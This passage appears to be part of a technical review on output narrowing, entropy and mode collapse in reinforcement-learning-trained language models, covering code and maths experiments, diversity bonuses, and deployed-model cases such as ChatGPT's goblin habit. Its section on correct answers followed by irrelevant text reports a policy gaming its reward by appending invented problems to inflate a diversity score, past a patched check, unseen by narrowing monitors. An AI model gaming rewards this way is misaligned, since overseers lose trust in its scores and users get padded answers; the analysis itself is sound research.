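TikTok's query rewriter comes closest to providing a complete series. For five months, Wen and colleagues trained a new candidate every week and deployed it only if its reward metrics improved and four other measures stayed within set limits: token entropy, surprisal, length and the share of rewrites cut off. They deployed 16 of the 20 candidates and rejected three because of the four measures alone. They say a reward-only test would have accepted those three, but they also describe the candidates' reward metrics as flat, and their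 rule requires an improvement. They never deployed the three, so we don't know whether the rejections were correct. Trying each rejected candidate on a small share of searches could have shown this.

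## Training on checkable answers

Training on checkable answers gives some evidence of how often outputs narrow when the reward is sound, which published failures can't show. The reward is correctness itself, judged by whether a maths answer matches the key or a program passes its tests. This setup is nearly the same as the control run in which a policy trains directly on the gold reward, so a faulty reward model cannot explain any narrowing.

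The match with the gold reward isn't perfect. Tests can miss a bug, so *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 6,753 programming problems with extra tests to catch wrong programs that would otherwise pass. A checker for maths usually reads only the final answer. That gap is harmless in most of the experiments below, but one policy exploited it.

### Accuracy and coverage

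*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a larger $k$, the measure shows coverage, or how many problems the policy can still solve when it gets several tries. To estimate it, one draws $n$ answers to a problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the correct ones, $c$:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

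The average over all problems is the reported figure.

Suppose a policy solves one problem 40% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 25% and its average pass@10 is 82%. Training then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@10 falls to 50%. This helps a user who takes the first answer but hurts one who draws ten programs and tests each. Whether the gold reward has fallen therefore depends on which of these users it represents.

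Training on a correct reward can reduce coverage, but it doesn't always. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) measured coverage as pass@10 before and after GRPO training with unit tests as the reward. Training started from versions of two code models that had received different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. All five versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost coverage, by 1.7 to 14.8 percentage points, while all four versions of a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 0.3 to 2.4 points.

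Accuracy may well have risen in one of the Qwen runs that lost coverage, the one with the least fine-tuning. Its pass@1 was 15% before reinforcement learning and between 28% and 34% in evaluations during it. However, those evaluations also gave a pass@10 of around 80%, while the separate evaluation after training gave 59.7%, so the two sets of figures are too far apart to combine.

*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner comparison, between two trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both were trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With plain GRPO, the model solved 76.8% of problems in one try (pass@1) and 87.9% within ten (pass@10). Adding a small bonus for diversity lowered pass@1 to 74.6% but raised pass@10 to 89.2%. These runs used a learned reward model during training, for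 a reason explained below, but the pass@k figures come from checked answers.

### Entropy when the reward is correctness or confidence

Jin and colleagues compared GRPO using rewards from real tests with training on *intrinsic rewards*, which are higher when the model is more confident in the tokens of its response, whether or not the program works. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward and varied how many times they trained on each batch of responses before generating new ones.

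| Reward | Passes over each batch | Trajectory entropy at the end | Final accuracy | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1 | 0.92 | 15.4% | 5,300 |
| Tests | 3 | 0.66 | 17.7% | 3,600 |
| Low token entropy | 3 | 0.007 | 8.3% | 8,170 |
| High probability of the response | 1 | 0.006 | 13.9% | 8,000 |
| Large lead of the likeliest token | 1 | 0.005 | 13.3% | 8,180 |

Trajectory entropy is the paper's measure of the policy's uncertainty over a whole response, and it started at about 1.05. With tests as the reward, the run with lower entropy was the more accurate one, so an alarm for falling entropy would have flagged the better policy. (The better run also had a looser limit on the size of each update.)

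The third row shows Jin and colleagues' worst result with the token-entropy reward. Accuracy peaked at 15.8% after 20 steps and then fell by almost half. The last two policies ended with slightly lower entropy, yet each lost less than two percentage points from its peak. An entropy close to zero therefore can't be used to tell how much accuracy a policy has lost.

Intrinsic rewards increase as the policy becomes more certain, so training on them optimises for low entropy. Concentration and exploitation therefore occur together by construction, which is no evidence that they would do so under another reward. In the test-based runs, by contrast, maximising a correct reward for about 100 steps lowered entropy only a little, so maximisation alone did not cause the extreme collapse in these experiments.

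Confidence also predicted correctness less well. After training on one of the intrinsic rewards, the policy's confidence was higher for both correct and incorrect programs, and the gap between them was smaller than after GRPO.

### Falling entropy in a research agent

Entropy also falls during successful learning, so one can check the reward as well. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for an agent that searches the web and inspects images, with up to 75 tool calls per task. They count a sustained fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. They then return to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resume training with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. They avoided a strong bonus from the start because it could interfere with learning from early successes.

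Long tasks magnify a small loss of variety. If an agent makes 75 choices per run and takes its most likely option 90% of the time, fewer than one run in 2,000 will consist entirely of most likely options. If the rate rises to 99%, 47% of runs will follow that same path.

The rule of returning to an earlier checkpoint when the reward stalls works only if the reward tracks quality. During overoptimisation the proxy reward never stalls, so the rule would miss the failures a diagnostic is supposed to catch. A stalled reward can also mean that the policy has learned all it can from the task, in which case going back wastes some computation but probably does little damage.

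### Rising entropy in agents that got worse

In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) found the opposite pattern in agents that carry out household tasks in a text game or shop on a simulated website. Entropy fell at first, as the policies learned to write valid actions. It then repeatedly rose sharply and subsided. During the surges, the reward often stalled or fell.

In the proposed mechanism, the agents' successful and failed runs were so similar that their hidden states overlapped, so an update that made a failed run less likely also made successful ones less likely. The lost probability spread over many poor alternatives, which raised the entropy. The more varied runs then overlapped less, so training could favour the successful ones again, and entropy fell until the runs were similar enough for it to surge again.

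Li and colleagues examined 1,024 runs at each of several checkpoints to see what the policies did during the surges. The policies repeated a larger share of sentences within a response and more often selected product options that weren't on the page. They also became less predictable, so these stages would fall in the lower row of the table if measured by entropy, among the runs whose outputs are not concentrated, but in the upper row if measured by a count of repeated sentences.

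Li and colleagues also added a training term that pushes the hidden states of successful and failed runs apart. With a Qwen model trained by GRPO, the term raised success by about 3 percentage points on each of the two tasks. With a Llama model, the final success rate was 0% under ordinary GRPO and 79.7% with the extra term. This supports the idea that overlapping hidden states contributed to the failures, though the term could also help in some other way.

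### Low entropy before reinforcement learning

Aphale and Liu asked whether entropy can warn of trouble before reinforcement learning even starts. They fine-tuned the Qwen code model on worked solutions for between 1 and 5.8 passes over the data, then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps. The figures are averages over three random seeds:

| Passes over the fine-tuning data | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Accuracy before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
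|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The most accurate starting model did worst. Across the 15 runs, the rank correlation with the best pass@10 was +0.69 for entropy and −0.75 for initial accuracy. Entropy was therefore no better a predictor than initial accuracy, provided one knows that higher accuracy predicts a lower pass@10. The number of fine-tuning passes predicted the order of the five averages perfectly, and developers know that number without measuring anything.

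The entropy measure is also very narrow, because Aphale and Liu computed it only for the first token of the answer, from the prompt alone. The longest-trained DeepSeek model had an entropy of 0.185 nats, only slightly above some of the Qwen models that deteriorated, yet its best pass@10 was 88.8%, as high as that of its less-trained versions.

Aphale and Liu explain the failures by the way GRPO learns. It draws a group of answers to each problem, eight in this case, and compares each reward with the group's average. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is nothing to learn from. For a policy that solves a problem with probability $p$, this happens with probability

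$$(1-p)^8+p^8$$

The expected share of groups that produce no training signal is 19% at an accuracy of 18.7%, 50% at 8.3% and 85% at 2%. In one run from the longest-trained Qwen model, accuracy fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200, by which point most groups should have produced no signal. The DeepSeek models started above 35% accuracy, where only about 3% of groups produce no signal.

This explains the slow recovery better than it explains the decline. A policy that receives no signal should perform about as well as before, but this one got much worse. Aphale and Liu suggest that the optimiser's momentum and weight decay eroded its ability. Its pass@10 rose from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400, so the policy wasn't entirely stuck.

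The effect was also much smaller in the more thorough evaluation, which used 128 answers per problem instead of 20. After GRPO, pass@10 was 59.7% for the least fine-tuned Qwen model and 55.3% for the most fine-tuned one, a gap of 4.4 points. The gap between the best scores during training was 32.5 points. Part of this difference may arise because one evaluation used the finished policies and the other used their best scores during training.

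Aphale and Liu tried raising entropy, which should have helped if low entropy caused the failures. They used label smoothing, which trains a model to leave some probability on every token in the vocabulary. The smoothed model's initial accuracy was 60%, the highest of any version, but its pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% at any evaluation during GRPO. Because pass@10 can't be lower than pass@1, its accuracy must have fallen to 21.4% or less by the first evaluation, at step 50. Vanishing signal cannot explain how that drop began, since at 60% accuracy fewer than 2% of groups are all right or all wrong. Their explanation is that smoothing spreads probability over useless tokens as well as useful ones, so it raises entropy without adding alternative solutions. They ran this experiment with only one seed.

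A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 didn't help either. The best pass@10 fell from 82.4% to 68.4% for the least fine-tuned model and from 52.7% to 46.1% for the most fine-tuned one, again with one seed.

Jin and colleagues provide another test of whether a low-entropy policy can recover. They trained policies on intrinsic rewards for 105 steps and then switched to GRPO on real tests for 40. One policy had an entropy of about 0.14 at the switch and reached only 12.0% accuracy. Another had an entropy of about 0.13 and reached 14.8%, close to the 15.1% of a policy that switched after 50 steps. The second result, reported in an appendix, is close to a full recovery, although they write in the main text that GRPO cannot make up for a late switch.

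### Changing the objective to restore diversity

Stronger evidence comes from changing how much variety a policy keeps and then measuring its accuracy. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that the reference model seldom gives. With a KL weight of $\beta=0.001$, an answer that the reference model gives a tenth as often as another needs only $0.001\times\log 10$, or 0.0023, extra points for the optimal policy to give both equally often. They report that quality and diversity both improved in language models and in models that design molecules.

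Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by the share of answers that give the same solution, which cancels the advantage that common answers have in ordinary training. Suppose 12 of 16 answers to a problem give the same correct solution, three give another correct one and one is wrong. Each of the 12 gets $1/0.75$, or 1.33 points. Each of the three would get $1/0.1875$, or 5.33, but a limit on large rewards might reduce this to 5. The wrong answer gets nothing, however unusual it is.

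They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, all of which are known. The score is the share of valid solutions that appear among the policy's samples:

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs that fit the observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

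These are large gains in coverage, but the score ignores wrong answers, so a policy could find more solutions while also making more mistakes. The gains also depended on the settings. On the causal puzzles, the result ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% depending on the group size and the limit on large rewards. The low figure came from groups of four, where an answer's frequency can only be a multiple of a quarter.

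In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues generated candidate drug molecules with a limit of 10,000 reward evaluations. Their method found 7,371 different molecules that scored above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for an established method. Above 0.85, it found 1,580, compared with 418. These counts depend on both quality and variety, so the improvement could come from better molecules, fewer repeats or both. The score is a proxy rather than a checked answer, because it is a computed estimate of how well a molecule binds and how easily chemists could make it.

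Both corrections rely on a high reward meaning a good answer. If the reward model is flawed, a rare output can score highly by exploiting it, and both methods would give that output extra weight. Their success with sound rewards does not show that they would be safe with a proxy reward.

### A bonus for different responses

Chen and colleagues reward diversity directly. Their method, DQO, draws four responses to a prompt, embeds each as a vector of length 1, and puts the similarities between them in a matrix $L$. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy maximises

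$$\sum_{i=1}^{4}r(x,y_i)+\alpha\log\det L,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of diversity. The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two responses with cosine similarity $s$, it is $1-s^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated.

A simple test shows why the determinant is preferable to the average distance between responses as a reward. Each policy was asked 100 times to recommend a city to visit. A policy trained by GRPO recommended Tokyo 97 times. A policy also rewarded for average distance split 85 of its answers between New Orleans and Asheville, since two groups that are far apart already give a large average. But responses within a group are nearly parallel, which brings the determinant close to zero. The policy rewarded for the determinant instead named 11 cities, although Budapest still took 45 of the 100 answers.

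In practice, the logarithm of a determinant near zero is a huge negative number that destabilises training. Chen and colleagues therefore add a multiple $\gamma$ of the identity matrix to $L$, with $\gamma=1$ by default. A smaller $\gamma$ penalises near-duplicates more severely. The GSM8K results cover a wide range of settings:

| Training | Distinct-4 | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.32 | 76.8% | 87.9% |
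| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 0.38 | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| DQO, $\alpha=1$ | 0.42 | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| DQO, $\alpha=5$ | 0.62 | 77.7% | 93.3% |
| DQO, $\alpha=2$, $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.88 | 63.5% | 91.3% |

Accuracy is about equal in the first four rows, since differences of a point or less mean little on a test of 1,319 questions. Coverage is 3 to 5 points higher with a diversity bonus. GRPO had therefore narrowed the policy, and the narrowing brought no measurable gain in accuracy. In the last row, too much pressure for variety lowers accuracy by 13 points, and coverage is no higher than with the mildest setting. A simple entropy bonus did as well as DQO here, but on a general instruction-following task it lowered the average quality score from 5.65 to 4.71, while DQO with $\alpha=1$ raised it to 5.92.

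More varied wording didn't guarantee coverage either. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that favours unlikely correct answers. Its distinct-4 was 0.86, much higher than GRPO's, but its pass@10 was only 80.4%.

### Correct answers followed by irrelevant text

Chen and colleagues first combined the diversity bonus with a check of the final answer. The policy learned to solve the problem, state the answer in the required format, and then keep writing about something else, so they trained on a reward model instead. In one case, the policy correctly answered that Gretchen had 110 coins, then set itself a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began to solve it.

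The extra text increased the reward because the checker graded only the final answer to the original question, while the diversity measure used an embedding of the whole response. Four correct solutions to an easy problem will be much alike, so adding unrelated material after each one raised the diversity score without lowering the correctness score.

The size of the incentive follows from the formula. With $\gamma=1$, DQO gives each response a bonus of

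$$\alpha\log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)},$$

where $L_{-i}$ is the similarity matrix without response $i$. For four identical responses, the bonus is $\alpha\log(5/4)$, or $0.22\alpha$. For four unrelated ones, it is $\alpha\log 2$, or $0.69\alpha$. If a correct answer earns 1 point and $\alpha=1$, irrelevant text can add up to 0.47 points without putting the correct answer at risk. Finding a second way to solve the problem would also earn a bonus, but it is harder and might lead to a mistake.

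Chen and colleagues tried to close the loophole by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that unrelated text would earn less reward. The policy then produced irrelevant text that resembled the prompt. In one response, it correctly added up the hours of Bobby's lunches and breaks, then made up a problem about how long Bobby walks his dog.

A learned reward model that scored the entire response stopped the exploit. In this case, the checkable reward was easier to exploit than the learned one because it covered less of the output. The damage doesn't show up in the policy's accuracy, since the final answers were correct. A gold reward that included the rest of the response would have fallen, because readers have no use for a second problem they didn't ask about.

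Here the policy exploited the reward without its outputs becoming narrower. Distinct-n and embedding distance would both have improved as the irrelevant text accumulated, so a monitor that checked for narrow outputs would have reported a healthy run. Lee and colleagues had the same problem when they rewarded variety as assessed by a judge model. Testing whether a policy has kept useful alternatives therefore requires a diversity measure that was not part of the reward.

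## Observation of deployed models

People who use or study a deployed chatbot may notice a recurring word or idea in its answers, but unlike the researchers who trained it, they usually can't see which reward it received. OpenAI's investigation of goblins in ChatGPT's answers is the best-documented case of hoarding in a deployed model, because the company could trace a word that people had noticed to a reward used in training.

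### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff began checking for verbal habits, and that a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared in metaphors, such as one a user reported, "because ovens are filthy little goblins" (Mother Jones, *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins*, 2026).

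An increase of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, which is still very few if the word started out in one answer in 10,000. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when some users complained, according to Gizmodo, that the word appeared in "almost every conversation". A second investigation found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Compared with all other responses, its rate of mentions per response was higher by a factor of

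$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

This ratio alone does not show that a reward was the cause. The personality had a system prompt, or set of standing instructions, that included an instruction to be playful. That prompt could produce more goblins even if training had never favoured them.

OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs from its reinforcement-learning runs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither, and checked which group each reward signal scored higher. Keeping the task the same matters because some tasks earn higher scores than others regardless of wording. One signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, consistently gave higher scores to outputs with these words, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

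That figure is the share of datasets in which outputs with a goblin had a higher average score, however small the difference. A dataset with averages of 7.01 and 7.00 would count as much as one with averages of 9 and 5. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the differences. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with a higher score in 16 of them. A fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 21 flips about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation if the datasets were independent.

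The audit compared different outputs, whereas a strict measure of uplift would swap the word within a single output. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. The word may have been a by-product of a style that the reward favoured as intended. It would have spread in either case, but we can't tell from the audit whether the reward overrated the word itself. Mother Jones attributes the higher scores to rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention such rankings or specify whether the signal came from a trained reward model.

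### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the words also became more common without it. Staff tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. This kind of spread is easy to miss because Nerdy's share of all mentions stays constant. If both rates triple, Nerdy still accounts for two thirds of mentions, so the problem could seem confined to one setting.

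OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through the training data. The reward makes playful answers more likely, and some of these mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often as training continues. Developers then reuse some of its outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to use the word. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The evidence for the loop is circumstantial, since OpenAI does not report training a comparison model without those examples.

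OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often once the personality was retired, but this drop could have happened without any change in the model. If the responses that would have used Nerdy mentioned creatures at the same rate as all the others, the overall rate would fall by about 66%.

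GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had spread. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the model's prompt that rules out goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's account ends with GPT-5.5, so it does not show whether removing the reward and filtering the data worked for models trained afterwards.

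### Why no evaluation gave a warning

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a falling evaluation score or a sudden jump in a training metric. The goblins may not have made the answers worse, in which case GPT-5.1 and its successors belong among the false alarms in the upper right cell of the table. Or the evaluations may have been unable to detect the harm because they scored answers one at a time. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming.

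The complaints support the second explanation, although people who enjoyed the goblins had less reason to write in. OpenAI reports no ratings comparing answers with and without creature words. Its account is good evidence that a reward favoured the words, but it does not establish that the gold reward fell.

Counting the word "goblin" revealed a pattern that the evaluations had missed, but only after someone had suggested it. OpenAI knew about the 175% increase in November but identified the reward that caused it only after the second investigation, when it could compare training outputs with their scores.

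### Words that chat models overuse

Outside researchers have had to work without those scores. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that language models had spread through scientific writing. They searched 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for words that had become significantly more frequent between 2020 and 2024. They kept the 50 with the largest increases, excluding words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". An increase alone was not enough to implicate language models, since "mash" had become ten times as common although ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. Juzek and Ward therefore had GPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept the 21 words that it used significantly more often than the human authors had. In the PubMed abstracts, "delves" had gone from 0.21 to 14.38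 occurrences per million words, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45.2.

Juzek and Ward then considered possible causes. The 21 words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific preprints than in GPT-3.5's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing the frequencies in its training data. They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words, and found no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants tended to prefer the other version, perhaps because they already associated the word with chatbots.

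Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared two versions of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The base version was trained only to predict text, and the Instruct version also went through instruction tuning and DPO. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's, and the rates for "underscore" were 4.3 and 124.9. The ratio for "nuanced" is very unstable, because 0.6 per million in a sample of 2.3 million words is about one occurrence. Still, of the 814 words that were significantly more frequent in the Instruct model's text than in the base model's, 813 were also significantly more frequent there than in the human-written second halves of the abstracts.

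This comparison comes close to measuring a policy against its reference model, but it can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the other changes Meta made between the two versions. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer the overused words. From thousands of generated abstracts, they chose the 30 pairs that differed most in their use of these words, with both abstracts in each pair similar in length and based on the same paper. They recruited 400 participants in Africa and Southeast Asia, since AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of the overused words.

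A preference this weak could be enough to cause mode collapse. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 points. The vinegar answer in the coffee-stain example had the same lead by accident, and a low $\beta$ turned it into near certainty.

However, the evidence for this preference is weaker than the study claims. Its main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between pairs of abstracts, and the study reports a $z$-value of 33.2 for it. But that value tests whether the share differs from zero, when it should test whether the share differs from 50%. With the same standard error, the $z$-value for that test is only about 1.5, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 13% of the time. In pairs where the word-heavy abstract contained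 "nuanced", only 46.6% of ratings favoured it.

Neither study measured a reward model's scores, so neither links the words to a reward. Even if raters do like "underscore", its overuse could annoy readers with different tastes, as Juzek and Ward suggest.

### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for mode collapse within and between models. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail, and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models produced the same one.

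For comparison, pairs drawn at random from all the answers had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of these pairs respond to different requests, so they differ in subject as well as in ideas. Jiang and colleagues describe the range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, provide a stricter comparison. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they paired responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". They identified different ideas with a language model that read the answers and, separately, with a clustering algorithm applied to the embeddings. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 by one method and 0.72 by the other.

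| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |

The comparison is rough because the top row comes from a test with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. The row may also count requests by their average similarity instead of counting single pairs, since Jiang and colleagues say they used the same setup as before. Pairs overall exceed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains under the stricter baseline. But a similarity of 0.8 does not establish that two answers express the same idea.

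The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. The answers from 25 models formed two visible groups on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model list what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study's models, and weaving in only 3.3%. In 750 answers from 15 other models, the shares were 80.5% for rivers and 13.6% for weavers. The answers were therefore highly concentrated on one metaphor, not two, with many rare alternatives.

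People have compared time to rivers since antiquity, so the models may be no narrower than human writers. Nobody has a matched set of human answers to check this against. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

A model that gives a narrow set of answers to one prompt may still be able to produce others. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to think of the metaphor that most language models would produce and then choose a different one. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, and the researchers did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

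Neither paper links the similarity to a reward. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on text from other models as possible causes. Errors specific to one developer's reward model would not explain why models from different developers are similar. Annotators' preference for typical text could explain it if all annotators share that preference, but so could similar pretraining data.

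Jiang and colleagues compared six public reward models with human ratings, using 25 ratings for each of 750 answers. The scores agreed less well with the ratings among answers of similar quality. This need not mean that reward models draw false distinctions between equally good answers, as in the coffee-stain example, because a correlation falls automatically when the answers differ less. If a reward model's score is the human rating plus independent noise of equal variance, the correlation is 0.71. Among answers whose ratings have only a quarter of that variance, it is 0.45, although the reward model's errors are no larger. There is also no evidence that any of the six was used to train the chat models.

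### A training method inferred from outputs

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, was an early attempt to explain narrow outputs, but it got the training method wrong. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer, and it often gave each successive token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci only slightly favoured 42.

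Raising the sampling temperature did not restore the lost variety. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the answers soon turned into nonsense. If someone changed a few words in the middle of an answer, the model often returned to the same closing sentence. It gave a much more even spread of numbers when prompted to imitate a Python interpreter.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Its author later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* explains that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. It also found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model, and some cases where RLHF models had higher entropy than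 base models.

Selecting highly rated samples can narrow a policy, much as best-of-n selection does, but the policy did not optimise a learned reward, so its narrow answers are not evidence of reward-model exploitation. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes a model that OpenAI had overoptimised against a learned reward for summaries. Its summaries followed one template and included misspellings such as "postponees". Both models repeated a template, and readers could not have told from the outputs that only the summariser had a reward model to exploit.

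Outside observers can send the same prompts to successive versions of a model to measure how common a habit is, whether it has spread to other kinds of request and when it changed. They need to hold settings such as personality constant. If the Nerdy personality's share of ChatGPT's responses had doubled to 5%, the overall rate of goblin mentions would have risen by about two thirds with no change to the model. Observers can also collect human ratings as a gold reward, but a low rating would not reveal the training reward or the cause of the habit.

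A habit can disappear from a deployed model's output without any change to the model, which can mislead observers. If OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins worked, programmers would have seen few mentions of them, although GPT-5.5 was unchanged. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.
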